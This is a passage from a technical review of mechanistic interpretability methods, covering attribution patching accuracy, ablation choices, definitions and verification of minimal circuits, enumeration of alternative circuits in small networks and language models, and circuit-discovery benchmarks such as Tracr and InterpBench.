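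The guarantee depends on the components' effects being roughly additive. If each subset includes a component with probability *p*, and effects interact only in pairs, the estimate is off by *p* times the sum of that component's interactions with all the others, so smaller subsets reduce the error. The test also assumes that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed.

### Newer estimators

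*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes relevance patching (RelP) as taking the gradient through a replacement model with the same forward pass as the original but a modified backward pass. For example, many networks use an activation function that multiplies its input *z* by the sigmoid of *z*, and RelP treats the sigmoid as a constant in the backward pass. At *z* = −1.28 the true slope is 0, so attribution patching predicts no effect from a patch that raises *z* to 3. RelP uses a slope of 0.22 and predicts an increase of 0.93. The true increase is 3.14, so RelP's estimate is closer but still much too low.

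Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared both methods with exact patching on 100 indirect object identification prompts. They patched the outputs of whole attention and MLP blocks (an MLP block contains a layer's neurons) and the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output. The table gives the correlation with the exact effects, first for attribution patching and then for RelP:

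| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

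RelP is better than attribution patching almost everywhere, but both methods are weak on Qwen2-7B, the largest model. Attribution patching does worst on large activations, as Nanda had warned it would for the residual stream. A high score, like a high rank correlation, doesn't guarantee that the estimated effect sizes are right.

Other methods follow the curve more closely. Integrated gradients averages the slope at several points between the two activations. In the sigmoid example, five evenly spaced points give −0.89, close to the true −0.88. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) instead adds a second-order term that accounts for how the slope changes. In the earlier squared-activation example, this term adds the 4 that attribution patching misses, raising the estimate from 4 to the correct 8. On the sigmoid, the correction only moves the estimate from −0.02 to −0.10,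 but splitting the patch into five steps and correcting each one gives −0.92.

Zhang and Wang tested these methods on 14 combinations of model and task. They took the five components with the largest exact effects and divided the average error by the range of the exact effects. These are seven of the results, in percent:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
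|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

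Attribution patching's error depended more on the task than on model size. In both small and large models, it was 15 to 22 percent on indirect objects and 42 to 69 percent on facts. The patches also differed, with a swapped name for indirect objects and a random token for facts, and the random token may be part of the reason the error was higher on facts.

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. They conclude that local repairs such as those in AtP\* are incomplete, but they did not include AtP\* in their comparison. Their criticism fits the attention repair better than the cancellation repair, which changes the gradient through later layers.

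The more accurate gradient estimates can take longer to compute than the exact effects. Zhang and Wang left out integrated gradients for the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models because it would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task, although they had exact effects for those models as the reference. Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that integrated gradients with eight points took 147 seconds for 256 neurons of a Gemma-2-9B layer on the indirect object task, while patching all 14,336 neurons exactly took 125 seconds.

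Their own method, Guided-AP, uses a few exact measurements to correct the other estimates. It patches 64 neurons chosen to represent the whole layer, takes the median error of their estimates, and shifts the estimate for every other neuron by that amount. It then patches the 192 neurons with the largest estimates among those remaining. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with spending the same time patching only the neurons with the largest estimates.

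The choice of the 64 neurons affects the error. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang calculated the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on two Gemma tasks. A researcher who checks only those neurons therefore learns little about the errors for lower-ranked ones.

Individual neurons have such small effects that rounding matters too. Recalculating the final step of the exact measurements with more digits reduced Guided-AP's advantage on Gemma to between 10 and 23 percent.

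Plain attribution patching had a total error of 1.8 percent of the total effect on facts in this study, whereas Zhang and Wang measured 60.8 percent for the same model on a similar task. This study covered all the neurons in a layer, while Zhang and Wang covered the five most important components. This study also measured the difference between two answers' scores, which Kramár and colleagues note may favour attribution patching because it avoids a final non-linear step. Error figures for attribution patching are therefore hard to interpret without these details.

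The agreement between attribution patching and exact patching can differ greatly between models, even on the same test. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. When they changed the instructions and patched selected layers, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π0.5. For instructions with reversed directions, such as "left" and "right", attribution patching gave effects close to zero for several layers of π0.5, while exact patching gave strongly negative ones. Without the reversed directions, the correlation for π0.5 was still only 0.097.

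Zhang and Wang cite a 2026 variance study by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, which found that a version of attribution patching for finding circuits gave unstable results when the prompts or settings changed.

### The effect depends on the replacement value

Suppose a component's activation is 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half, the model outputs it unchanged, and the loss is the squared change in the output. The average loss is 26 when the activation is replaced with zero, 4 when it is replaced with the activation from a paired prompt that always has the other value, 2 when it is replaced with the activation from a random input, and 1 when it is replaced with the mean. All four are exact measurements of the component's importance.

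Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain such differences by noting that replacing a component's activation deletes the information it carried and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. For instance, setting the activation to zero may give the later layers a value they never received in training. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace the activation with the constant that gives the lowest average loss, a method they call optimal ablation.

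No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. If such a replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the losses from constant replacements, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Zero, the mean and a value from a random input are all independent of the input, but a value from a matched prompt is not, because the prompt was chosen to resemble the input.

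For the median component in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the loss from optimal ablation was 11 percent of the loss from zero ablation, 18 percent of that from ablation with random inputs, and 33 percent of that from mean ablation. The methods also ranked components differently. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from matched prompts, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

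The optimal constant has no formula, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. This search is itself a heuristic, with no proof that the constant it finds is optimal, so the measured loss is an upper bound on the true minimum.

Matched prompts are still better for some questions. When two prompts differ only in a name, patching isolates the components that carry the name. A component that detects that a name is needed has the same activation on both prompts, so patching it has exactly zero effect, even if the model could not do the task without it.

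The measured effect also depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose either of two heads can supply the right name. Replacing one head's activation in a run that gives the right answer has zero effect, because the other head still supplies the name. But each head shows the full effect when its activation is copied from that run into one where neither head has the name, because either copy is enough to restore the answer.

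## Circuits: fast search against enumeration and formal verification

Testing components one at a time does not show which ones make up a circuit, because removing a component that has a backup can have no effect. To find the smallest circuit, researchers have to test sets of components, which they have done exactly, or nearly so, for small image classifiers, toy logic networks, and groups of about a dozen components inside language models.

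### Four grades of minimal circuit

Researchers use the word "minimal" for several different properties. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades and illustrate them with their six-node XOR network. In that network, node 1 carries *x*₂, nodes 2 and 3 carry *x*₁, nodes 4 and 5 carry *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, node 6 carries 0, and the output is *x*₂. The last column counts how many of its 16 faithful circuits meet each definition:

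| Grade | Definition | Example | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is such that removing it breaks the circuit | All six nodes | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | Nodes 1, 2 and 3 | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | Nodes 2 and 4 | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere has fewer components | Node 1 | 1 |

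The full network is quasi-minimal because removing node 1 changes the output, even though node 6 does nothing. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 together form a locally minimal circuit, but removing both 2 and 3 leaves node 1, which works alone. Nodes 2 and 4 form a subset-minimal circuit because they give *x*₂ together and neither does so alone, but this circuit is twice the size of the smallest one.

Only a cardinally minimal circuit gives the correct optimality gap. If a benchmark used nodes 1, 2 and 3 as its reference, a tool that returned five nodes would appear to have two extra nodes when it has four.

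The weaker grades are popular because they take little compute to find. A quick binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit. Finding a locally minimal circuit may take repeated greedy passes, because deleting one component can make another, checked earlier, removable. For a network of 1,000 components, this can take up to about 500,000 checks.

Niels and Iván, two participants in the 2023–24 winter cohort of MATS, a research training programme, found a similar weakness in the criteria from *Interpretability in the Wild*. In their example, component A does the task alone, while two other components always output −1 and +1, which cancel out. The three together pass the tests for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and so does A alone. If a researcher merges the two cancelling components into one, the larger circuit fails the minimality test, because the merged component always outputs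 0. Whether a circuit counts as minimal therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides the network.

Exact studies can have the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) measured every subset of small groups of neurons, but its original minimality check removed only one neuron at a time. Yavuz later corrected the check to test all the smaller subsets.

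### When greedy deletion gets stuck

A second example from Hadad and colleagues uses ordinary arithmetic. The input *x* is between 0 and 1, and three nodes compute ReLU(*x*), ReLU(*x*) and *x*. The output is the first minus the second plus the third, which equals *x*. Deleting the first node gives 0, deleting the second gives 2*x*, and deleting the third gives 0. Deleting any one node changes the output, so a greedy search removes nothing and returns all three nodes, although the third alone would be enough.

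Trying the nodes in a different order doesn't help, because no single deletion works. The gap can also be arbitrarily large. With 50 cancelling pairs, the search keeps 101 nodes, although one node is still enough.

If faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that a faithful circuit stays faithful when components are added, a single pass of greedy search always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful one. When the search tried to delete a component found only in the larger circuit, the remaining components still included the whole smaller circuit. They were therefore faithful, and the search would have deleted the component.

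The result may still not be the smallest circuit, just as the search in the spam filter example could end with two words instead of one.

Ordinary ablation with zeros is not monotonic, as the ReLU network shows. Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter test can be monotonic. The circuit must match the model on every input in some region, for any values of the outside components that inputs from the same region or a larger one could produce. A component added to the circuit takes its real value, which is one of the values the test already covered. The larger circuit is therefore tested only on cases that the smaller one has passed.

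The proof relies on the demanding assumption that any combination of allowed values can occur together. In the six-node network, nodes 2 and 3 always agree, so the assumption fails, and monotonicity fails with it. When the nodes outside the circuit all take their values from some other input, node 1 alone passes the test because the other five cancel out whatever that input is. Nodes 1 and 2 together fail because node 3 no longer cancels node 2 when the two inputs have different values of *x*₁. Neurons in trained networks are often correlated too, so the guarantee may not strictly hold for them.

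### Checking a circuit on every input in a region

To test a circuit, Hadad and colleagues join the full model to a copy with everything outside the circuit replaced by zeros, and both receive the same input. A neural network verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every input in a given region.

They ran the same greedy search in two versions on four small image models. The sampling version deleted a component if the circuit still matched the model on a batch of images, normally three. The certified version also required a proof that the match would survive any small change to those images. The components were neurons in the digit classifier, which has just over 30, and convolutional filters in the others, which have 72 (photographs), 48 (traffic signs) and 8 (runways). These are averages over at least 100 batches per model:

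| Images | Sampled circuits: size | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Certified circuits: size | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

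All the certified circuits held across the region, as expected, because the search rejected every deletion it couldn't prove safe. The results for the sampled circuits are more informative because they show how often a match on a few images fails to extend to nearly identical ones. These results don't measure the accuracy of established tools such as ACDC, because the baseline was the same greedy search with a weaker test.

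The sampled circuits mostly failed by leaving components out, as Anchor's explanations did. On the digits, they lacked an average of 4.1 neurons that the certified circuits had, and had an average of only 0.8 that the certified circuits lacked.

The sampled and certified circuits in the table are fairly close in size, but they differed more in other settings. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes five times as large to the digits, none of the sampled circuits held, and the certified ones grew to 28.8 neurons, nearly the whole network. Under a looser requirement, that the circuit preserve only half of the winning class's lead over the runner-up, 73 percent of the sampled circuits held, but the certified ones were more than twice as large (12.0 neurons compared with 5.2).

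Another experiment kept the image fixed and let the components outside the circuit take any values that slightly altered versions of the image would give them. Of the circuits that the search had found using zeros as replacements, 38 to 58 percent passed, depending on the model. For circuits found using averages, the range was 33 to 63 percent. These figures exclude checks that ran out of time, including 31 percent of the checks for photographs.

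On the digits, the certified circuits in this experiment had 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for the circuits found with zeros. This is probably because a slightly altered image gives a component nearly its original activation, which disturbs the model less than a zero does. If the region contained only the original image, even an empty circuit would pass, because every replacement would equal the original activation. The size of a certified circuit therefore means little unless the researcher also states the region.

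### A lower bound from blocking sets

To prove that a faithful circuit is also the smallest possible, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal breaks the full model. If faithfulness is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. A smallest set of components that meets this requirement is called a minimum hitting set. No faithful circuit can be smaller than a minimum hitting set of the blocking sets found so far, so if that hitting set is itself faithful, it is certified as a smallest possible faithful circuit.

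Suppose a circuit is faithful if it contains A and also contains either B or both C and D. A greedy search that deletes B first ends with A, C and D. Testing single removals from the full model finds one blocking set (a set whose removal breaks faithfulness), {A}, which shows only that a faithful circuit needs at least one component. Testing pairs adds {B, C} and {B, D}. The smallest set with a component from each of the three blocking sets is {A, B}. It is faithful, so the optimum has two components and the greedy result has an optimality gap of one component, or 50 percent.

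Finding such a bound can take far fewer checks than ruling out small circuits directly, as He and colleagues did for single heads and pairs in GPT-2 small. If removing any one of ten components breaks the model, then no faithful circuit has fewer than ten components, and showing this takes one check per component. Ruling out every set of nine directly would take millions of checks even in a network of 31 components. Unlike the bound, though, direct checking doesn't require monotonicity.

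Redundancy weakens the bound. If any one of four identical components is enough, the only blocking set contains all four. A search that stops at sets of three finds nothing and gives a lower bound of zero, although the smallest circuit has one component.

Hadad and colleagues tried the method on 50 digit images with blocking sets of up to three neurons. Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-complete, but existing solvers usually handle it well, and most of the computation went into the thousands of verifier calls for each image. In some runs the greedy circuit was as large as the bound, which proves it optimal if faithfulness is monotonic. In others the verifier confirmed that the hitting set was itself a faithful circuit. Where neither happened, the bound still limited how far the greedy circuit could be from the optimum. No circuit they found was smaller than its bound, which gives some support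 to the monotonicity assumption. They left out of the results one image for which an empty circuit passed the test.

### Every circuit and every interpretation

Méloux and colleagues used full enumeration to count interpretations as well as circuits. After finding the 85 perfect circuits in their small XOR network, they looked for ways to describe each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. The circuits averaged 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

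A simple network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Its first neuron computes *x*₁ + *x*₂, its second computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5), and the output is three times the first minus four times the second.

| Inputs equal to 1 | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

The output is *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and two different descriptions of how the network computes it are correct for every input. If a researcher counts the first neuron as "on" at 1 or above and the second as "on" only at 1.5, the first is an OR gate, the second is an AND gate, and the network computes "the first but not the second". If the researcher instead counts the first as "on" only at 2 and the second as "on" at 0.5 or above, the first is the AND gate, the second is the OR gate, and the network computes "the second but not the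 first".

The number of interpretations grows very quickly with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from 2 to 5 neurons, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000.

Even these figures are undercounts. To limit the computation, Méloux and colleagues used a sparsity cut-off of 0.3, which excluded the densest circuits. They also matched each gate to a single neuron, so they didn't count interpretations in which two neurons jointly represent one gate. When they ran the full search without the cut-off on a different network, they found 59 circuits with 114,230 interpretations in total, or about 1,900 per circuit. This is more than three times the earlier average, although some of the difference may come from the change of network.

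XOR is an unusually simple task, and a network may be able to compute it in many ways. Méloux and colleagues therefore also trained a larger network on images of handwritten digits. Enumerating all of its circuits was impossible, so they searched only the last layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any alternatives in the earlier layers would add to that number.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for places in the network that implement it. This didn't give a unique answer either, because several algorithms fitted the same network and a single algorithm could fit in more than one place.

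### Alternative circuits in language models

Yavuz looked for similar alternatives in language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, starting from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed 18 neurons. This shows that the 18 neurons matter as a group, but not how many of them are necessary.

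Yavuz used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" An intervention flipped the answer if the model then gave "Simba" a higher score than "Scar". Yavuz measured the effects of all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons:

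| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Size of the smallest flipping subset | Flipped questions with non-overlapping flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 |

Replacing 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. The selected group was usually larger than necessary, and in 17 of the 28 flipped cases, two non-overlapping subsets of it could each flip the answer alone. These results are exact only for the 12 selected neurons, and the model may contain other sufficient sets. Yavuz identified the non-overlapping subsets from the scores and did not check the text the model would generate.

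Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the correct answer had a small lead. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead of less than 4 points, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the 4-point cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the finding is tentative, but arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1 point. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, so the 12 can be split into three non-overlapping sets that each flip it. If the lead is 6.5, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven out of 12 must overlap.

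In this example, the alternatives are interchangeable contributors to one total, not rival algorithms. The real effects were also close to additive. A scaled sum of the neurons' individual effects explained a median of 84 to 90 percent of the variation between subsets, depending on the model.

Enumerating whole circuits is infeasible, but separate searches of the same model can return very different circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports two circuits with perfect accuracy on indirect object identification that share only 4.1 percent of their combined parts.

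Circuits with different connections may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, and the researchers varied how common those tokens were in the training data. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but the connections specific to one group of tokens also helped with the others. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

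To show that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. Their method then found differences in the structure and function of the circuits.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, however, Mahale (2026) found that circuits varied widely with the settings used to find them. Mahale ran circuit discovery for indirect object identification on GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their connections. Their behaviour was also nearly unrelated, with an agreement score of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The most common conclusion, from 41 percent of the circuits, was that indirect object identification depends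 mainly on many components in early layers. The next most common, from 28 percent, was that it depends on a few components in late layers.

Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the inputs, while Mahale changed the ablation method, the measure of faithfulness, the size of the circuit and other settings. Many of Mahale's circuits were therefore found using different objectives, and there is no reason to expect them to be interchangeable. So Mahale's result is a poor estimate of how many circuits tie for the optimum of one objective. It is still a problem for anyone who wants to report "the" circuit, because all the settings came from published tools.

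Comparing small circuits with large ones explained only some of the disagreement. Among circuits of the same size, 27 percent of pairs still differed on whether early, middle or late layers matter most. For random circuits of the same sizes, the figure was 38 percent.

### What a benchmark should reward

Overlap with a single reference circuit is a poor score when many circuits are equally good, and Méloux and colleagues question whether explanations need to be unique. Any explanation that lets researchers predict and control a model may be good enough if that is its purpose, but they need stricter criteria than they use now if understanding a model requires one true explanation.

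In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue more optimistically that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that an explanation's fit to a model is well defined. This is compatible with the enumeration results, because many explanations can share the top score, as the 85 perfect XOR circuits do.

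The right score also depends on the user's goal. Someone who wants to switch a behaviour off needs a blocking set rather than a circuit. In the example with components A to D, the circuit {A, C, D} is faithful, but removing C and D changes nothing because B remains. The smallest blocking set is {A}. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under monotonicity, the smallest blocking set is the minimum hitting set of all the faithful circuits, so this user needs to know the alternative circuits too.

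Backup components raise a similar issue. Niels and Iván describe a model that needs components A and B₁, and in which B₂ takes over if B₁ is removed. The smallest faithful circuits are {A, B₁} and {A, B₂}. The completeness criterion in *Interpretability in the Wild* requires all three components, because a circuit without the backup fails when B₁ is removed, while the full model still works. The three-component circuit would therefore count as 50 percent too large on a benchmark based on size, even though it is the only one of these circuits that meets the completeness criterion.

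One way to handle ties is to give credit only for parts that most solutions share. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This worked well for their circuits, which had a large common core, but other sets of solutions may not have one. For example, the six-node XOR network has five subset-minimal circuits, {1}, {2, 4}, {2, 5}, {3, 4} and {3, 5}, and no node appears in more than two of them.

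Makou and colleagues also recommend testing only the connections the search selected. The common alternative is to keep every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection, and this raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A benchmark that uses the alternative scores tools partly on connections outside their selection.

A benchmark could also reward stability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) runs a circuit discovery tool on many random subsets of the data and leaves out components whose inclusion is unstable. It guarantees that the resulting circuit stays the same under a limited number of changes to the data set. The circuits were also smaller and worked better on unfamiliar data. But the guarantee doesn't cover size or uniqueness, so a tool that always returned nodes 2 and 4 of the XOR network would be perfectly stable even though it never found the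 smallest circuit.

A more ambitious option is to count two answers as the same if they describe the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, study how to determine whether two models share an interpretation. Fully enumerated networks would be a good test for such methods, because researchers could check whether a method groups equivalent circuits together and separates different ones.

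For groups of neurons, Yavuz recommends reporting the sizes of all the sufficient subsets, the model's original lead for the correct answer, and a control that uses activations from other questions. An earlier experiment on questions about capital cities showed why this control is needed. Setting the activations of 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the lead barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so the neurons probably carried no information about any particular city. Yavuz had measured all 4,096 subsets of this group exactly, but the measurements with zeros alone would not have revealed the problem.

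## Circuits: tests on models whose mechanism is known

When a network is too large to enumerate, researchers can test search tools on models whose mechanism is known. The projects Tracr and InterpBench have supplied such models since 2023.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP block does. A select-aggregate operation chooses which positions to read and averages their values, as an attention head does.

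One example program outputs, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input a, x, b, x, the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The program first marks each x with 1 and every other token with 0, then averages the marks up to the current position.

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. It lists the values that each operation could output, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite.
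3. It translates each operation into an MLP block or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
4. It assigns these parts to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable may use.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The compiled example's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the running share. Attention and MLP blocks have to alternate, starting with attention, so the model has two of each, and its first attention block and last MLP block do nothing.

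Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and their variables never share dimensions, whereas many researchers think trained networks pack several variables into the same dimensions. A search tool that does well on compiled models may therefore be relying on their sparse weights and separate variables.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 more natural networks to follow known circuits. For 85 of them the circuit comes from a Tracr program, and for the last it is a simplified version of the hand-found circuit for indirect object identification. The researchers assigned each part of the circuit to a component of a new network, which also had spare components with no assigned role. They then trained the network with three penalties:

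- The first applies when the network gives a wrong answer.
- The second applies to components with a role. Training copies such a component's activation from another input, makes the same swap in the original circuit, and penalizes any difference between the two outputs.
- The third applies to spare components. Training swaps one of their activations in the same way and penalizes any change in the output.

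The third penalty closes a loophole in an earlier method, which used only the first two. Suppose a network should output 3*x* + 2 and only node A should have a role. Let A compute 3*x*, B compute *x* and C compute 2 − *x*. The sum is always right, and swapping A's value also gives the right result, because B and C still add up to 2. But swapping B's value alone changes the output, even though B should have no role.

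Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until they passed every swap on a validation set. In later tests of these models and the indirect object model, swapping a spare component usually changed no outputs and never changed more than 9 percent. In one example they plotted, the weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. The models are still tiny and perform one task each. The indirect object model has 24 attention heads.

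### What is exact about a built-in circuit

A Tracr model's weights carry out the program by construction, whereas an InterpBench model has only passed the swaps on sampled inputs, which is weaker evidence than a proof for all inputs.

Neither project proves that the built-in circuit is the smallest faithful one, or the only one. The evidence for the InterpBench circuits also depends on the type of ablation. Replacing a spare component's activation with its mean had almost no effect on the output, but replacing it with zero sometimes had a large effect. In the worst model, zeroing the median spare component changed 75 percent of the outputs. Gupta and colleagues concede that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. A likely cause is that the third penalty lets a spare component contribute a constant to the output,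 which zeroing removes but swaps leave in place.

### The search algorithms

Most of the tools tested on these models search for connections between components. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 such connections at the level of heads and MLP blocks. Each tool needs a set of prompts and a corrupted version of each prompt, with some detail changed so that the answer is different.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, an algorithm that starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each component, it replaces the signal on one incoming connection with the signal from the corrupted prompt. If this moves the output further from the full model's by less than a set threshold, ACDC deletes the connection permanently and tries the next one.

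Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient estimate from attribution patching to every connection at once and keeps those with the highest scores. EAP-IG does the same with integrated gradients, which makes it less vulnerable to saturation.

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduces Edge Pruning, which gives each connection a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the connection carries its real signal, at 0 it carries the corrupted one, and in between it carries a mixture. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes most of them towards 0. The algorithm then rounds each number to 0 or 1. An older method, Subnetwork Probing, does much the same for whole components, and researchers have since adapted it to connections.

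EAP and ACDC handle backup connections differently. If either of two connections is enough, removing only one has no effect, so EAP discards both even if its estimates are perfect. ACDC deletes the first and then keeps the second, because deleting it would now have an effect.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the cost of three algorithms on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Each circuit left out about 96.6 percent of the connections. The scores are KL divergences, which measure how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's (0 means they are identical):

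| Algorithm | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Using 32 GPUs, Edge Pruning also found a circuit for evaluating true-or-false expressions in CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. The circuit has 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million connections and was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the full model. EAP's circuits for identifying indirect objects clearly have a large optimality gap, since Edge Pruning found much better ones of the same size. But nobody knows the optimum for these models, so the gap for Edge Pruning is unknown.

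### Recovery of two compiled circuits

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr models, one that computes the share of x's and one that reverses a list. They ran it with many thresholds and summarized the results as the area under a curve of true against false discoveries. An area of 1 means some threshold returns exactly the reference circuit. When ACDC replaced the model's signals with those from corrupted prompts, it scored 0.60 on the first model and 0.20 on the second. When it replaced them with zeros, it scored 1.00 on both.

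Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, traced the low scores to the reference circuits. In the model that computes the share of x's, one connection in the reference only carries token positions to an attention head. Positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection looks unnecessary when its signal is replaced with one from another prompt, but essential when the signal is replaced with zeros, which delete the information. Conmy and colleagues had run searches that used signals from other prompts, but scored them against the circuits that are correct for zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the circuits that are correct for signals from other prompts, ACDC and adapted versions of two other methods all recovered them perfectly.

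Edge Pruning also recovered both circuits perfectly when Bhaskar and colleagues tested it with zeros throughout. This is fairly weak evidence in its favour, because ACDC had already done the same with zeros. Both programs are very simple, and a test that several methods pass perfectly can't rank them.

### Recovery on InterpBench

InterpBench separates the methods better. Gupta and colleagues ran five of them on the 16 main models and scored them by the same kind of area. ACDC did best overall, though its lead over EAP-IG was not statistically significant. Subnetwork Probing for connections came a close third. ACDC clearly beat the original Subnetwork Probing, with a 74 percent chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method. Earlier comparisons, which relied mainly on circuits found by hand, had not separated these two methods.

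Plain EAP did poorly, but this may be partly due to the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models to pass every swap. Ordinary language models aren't trained this way, so EAP's score here may understate its accuracy on them. ACDC and EAP-IG didn't differ significantly, but with only 16 models, this is limited evidence that they are equally good.

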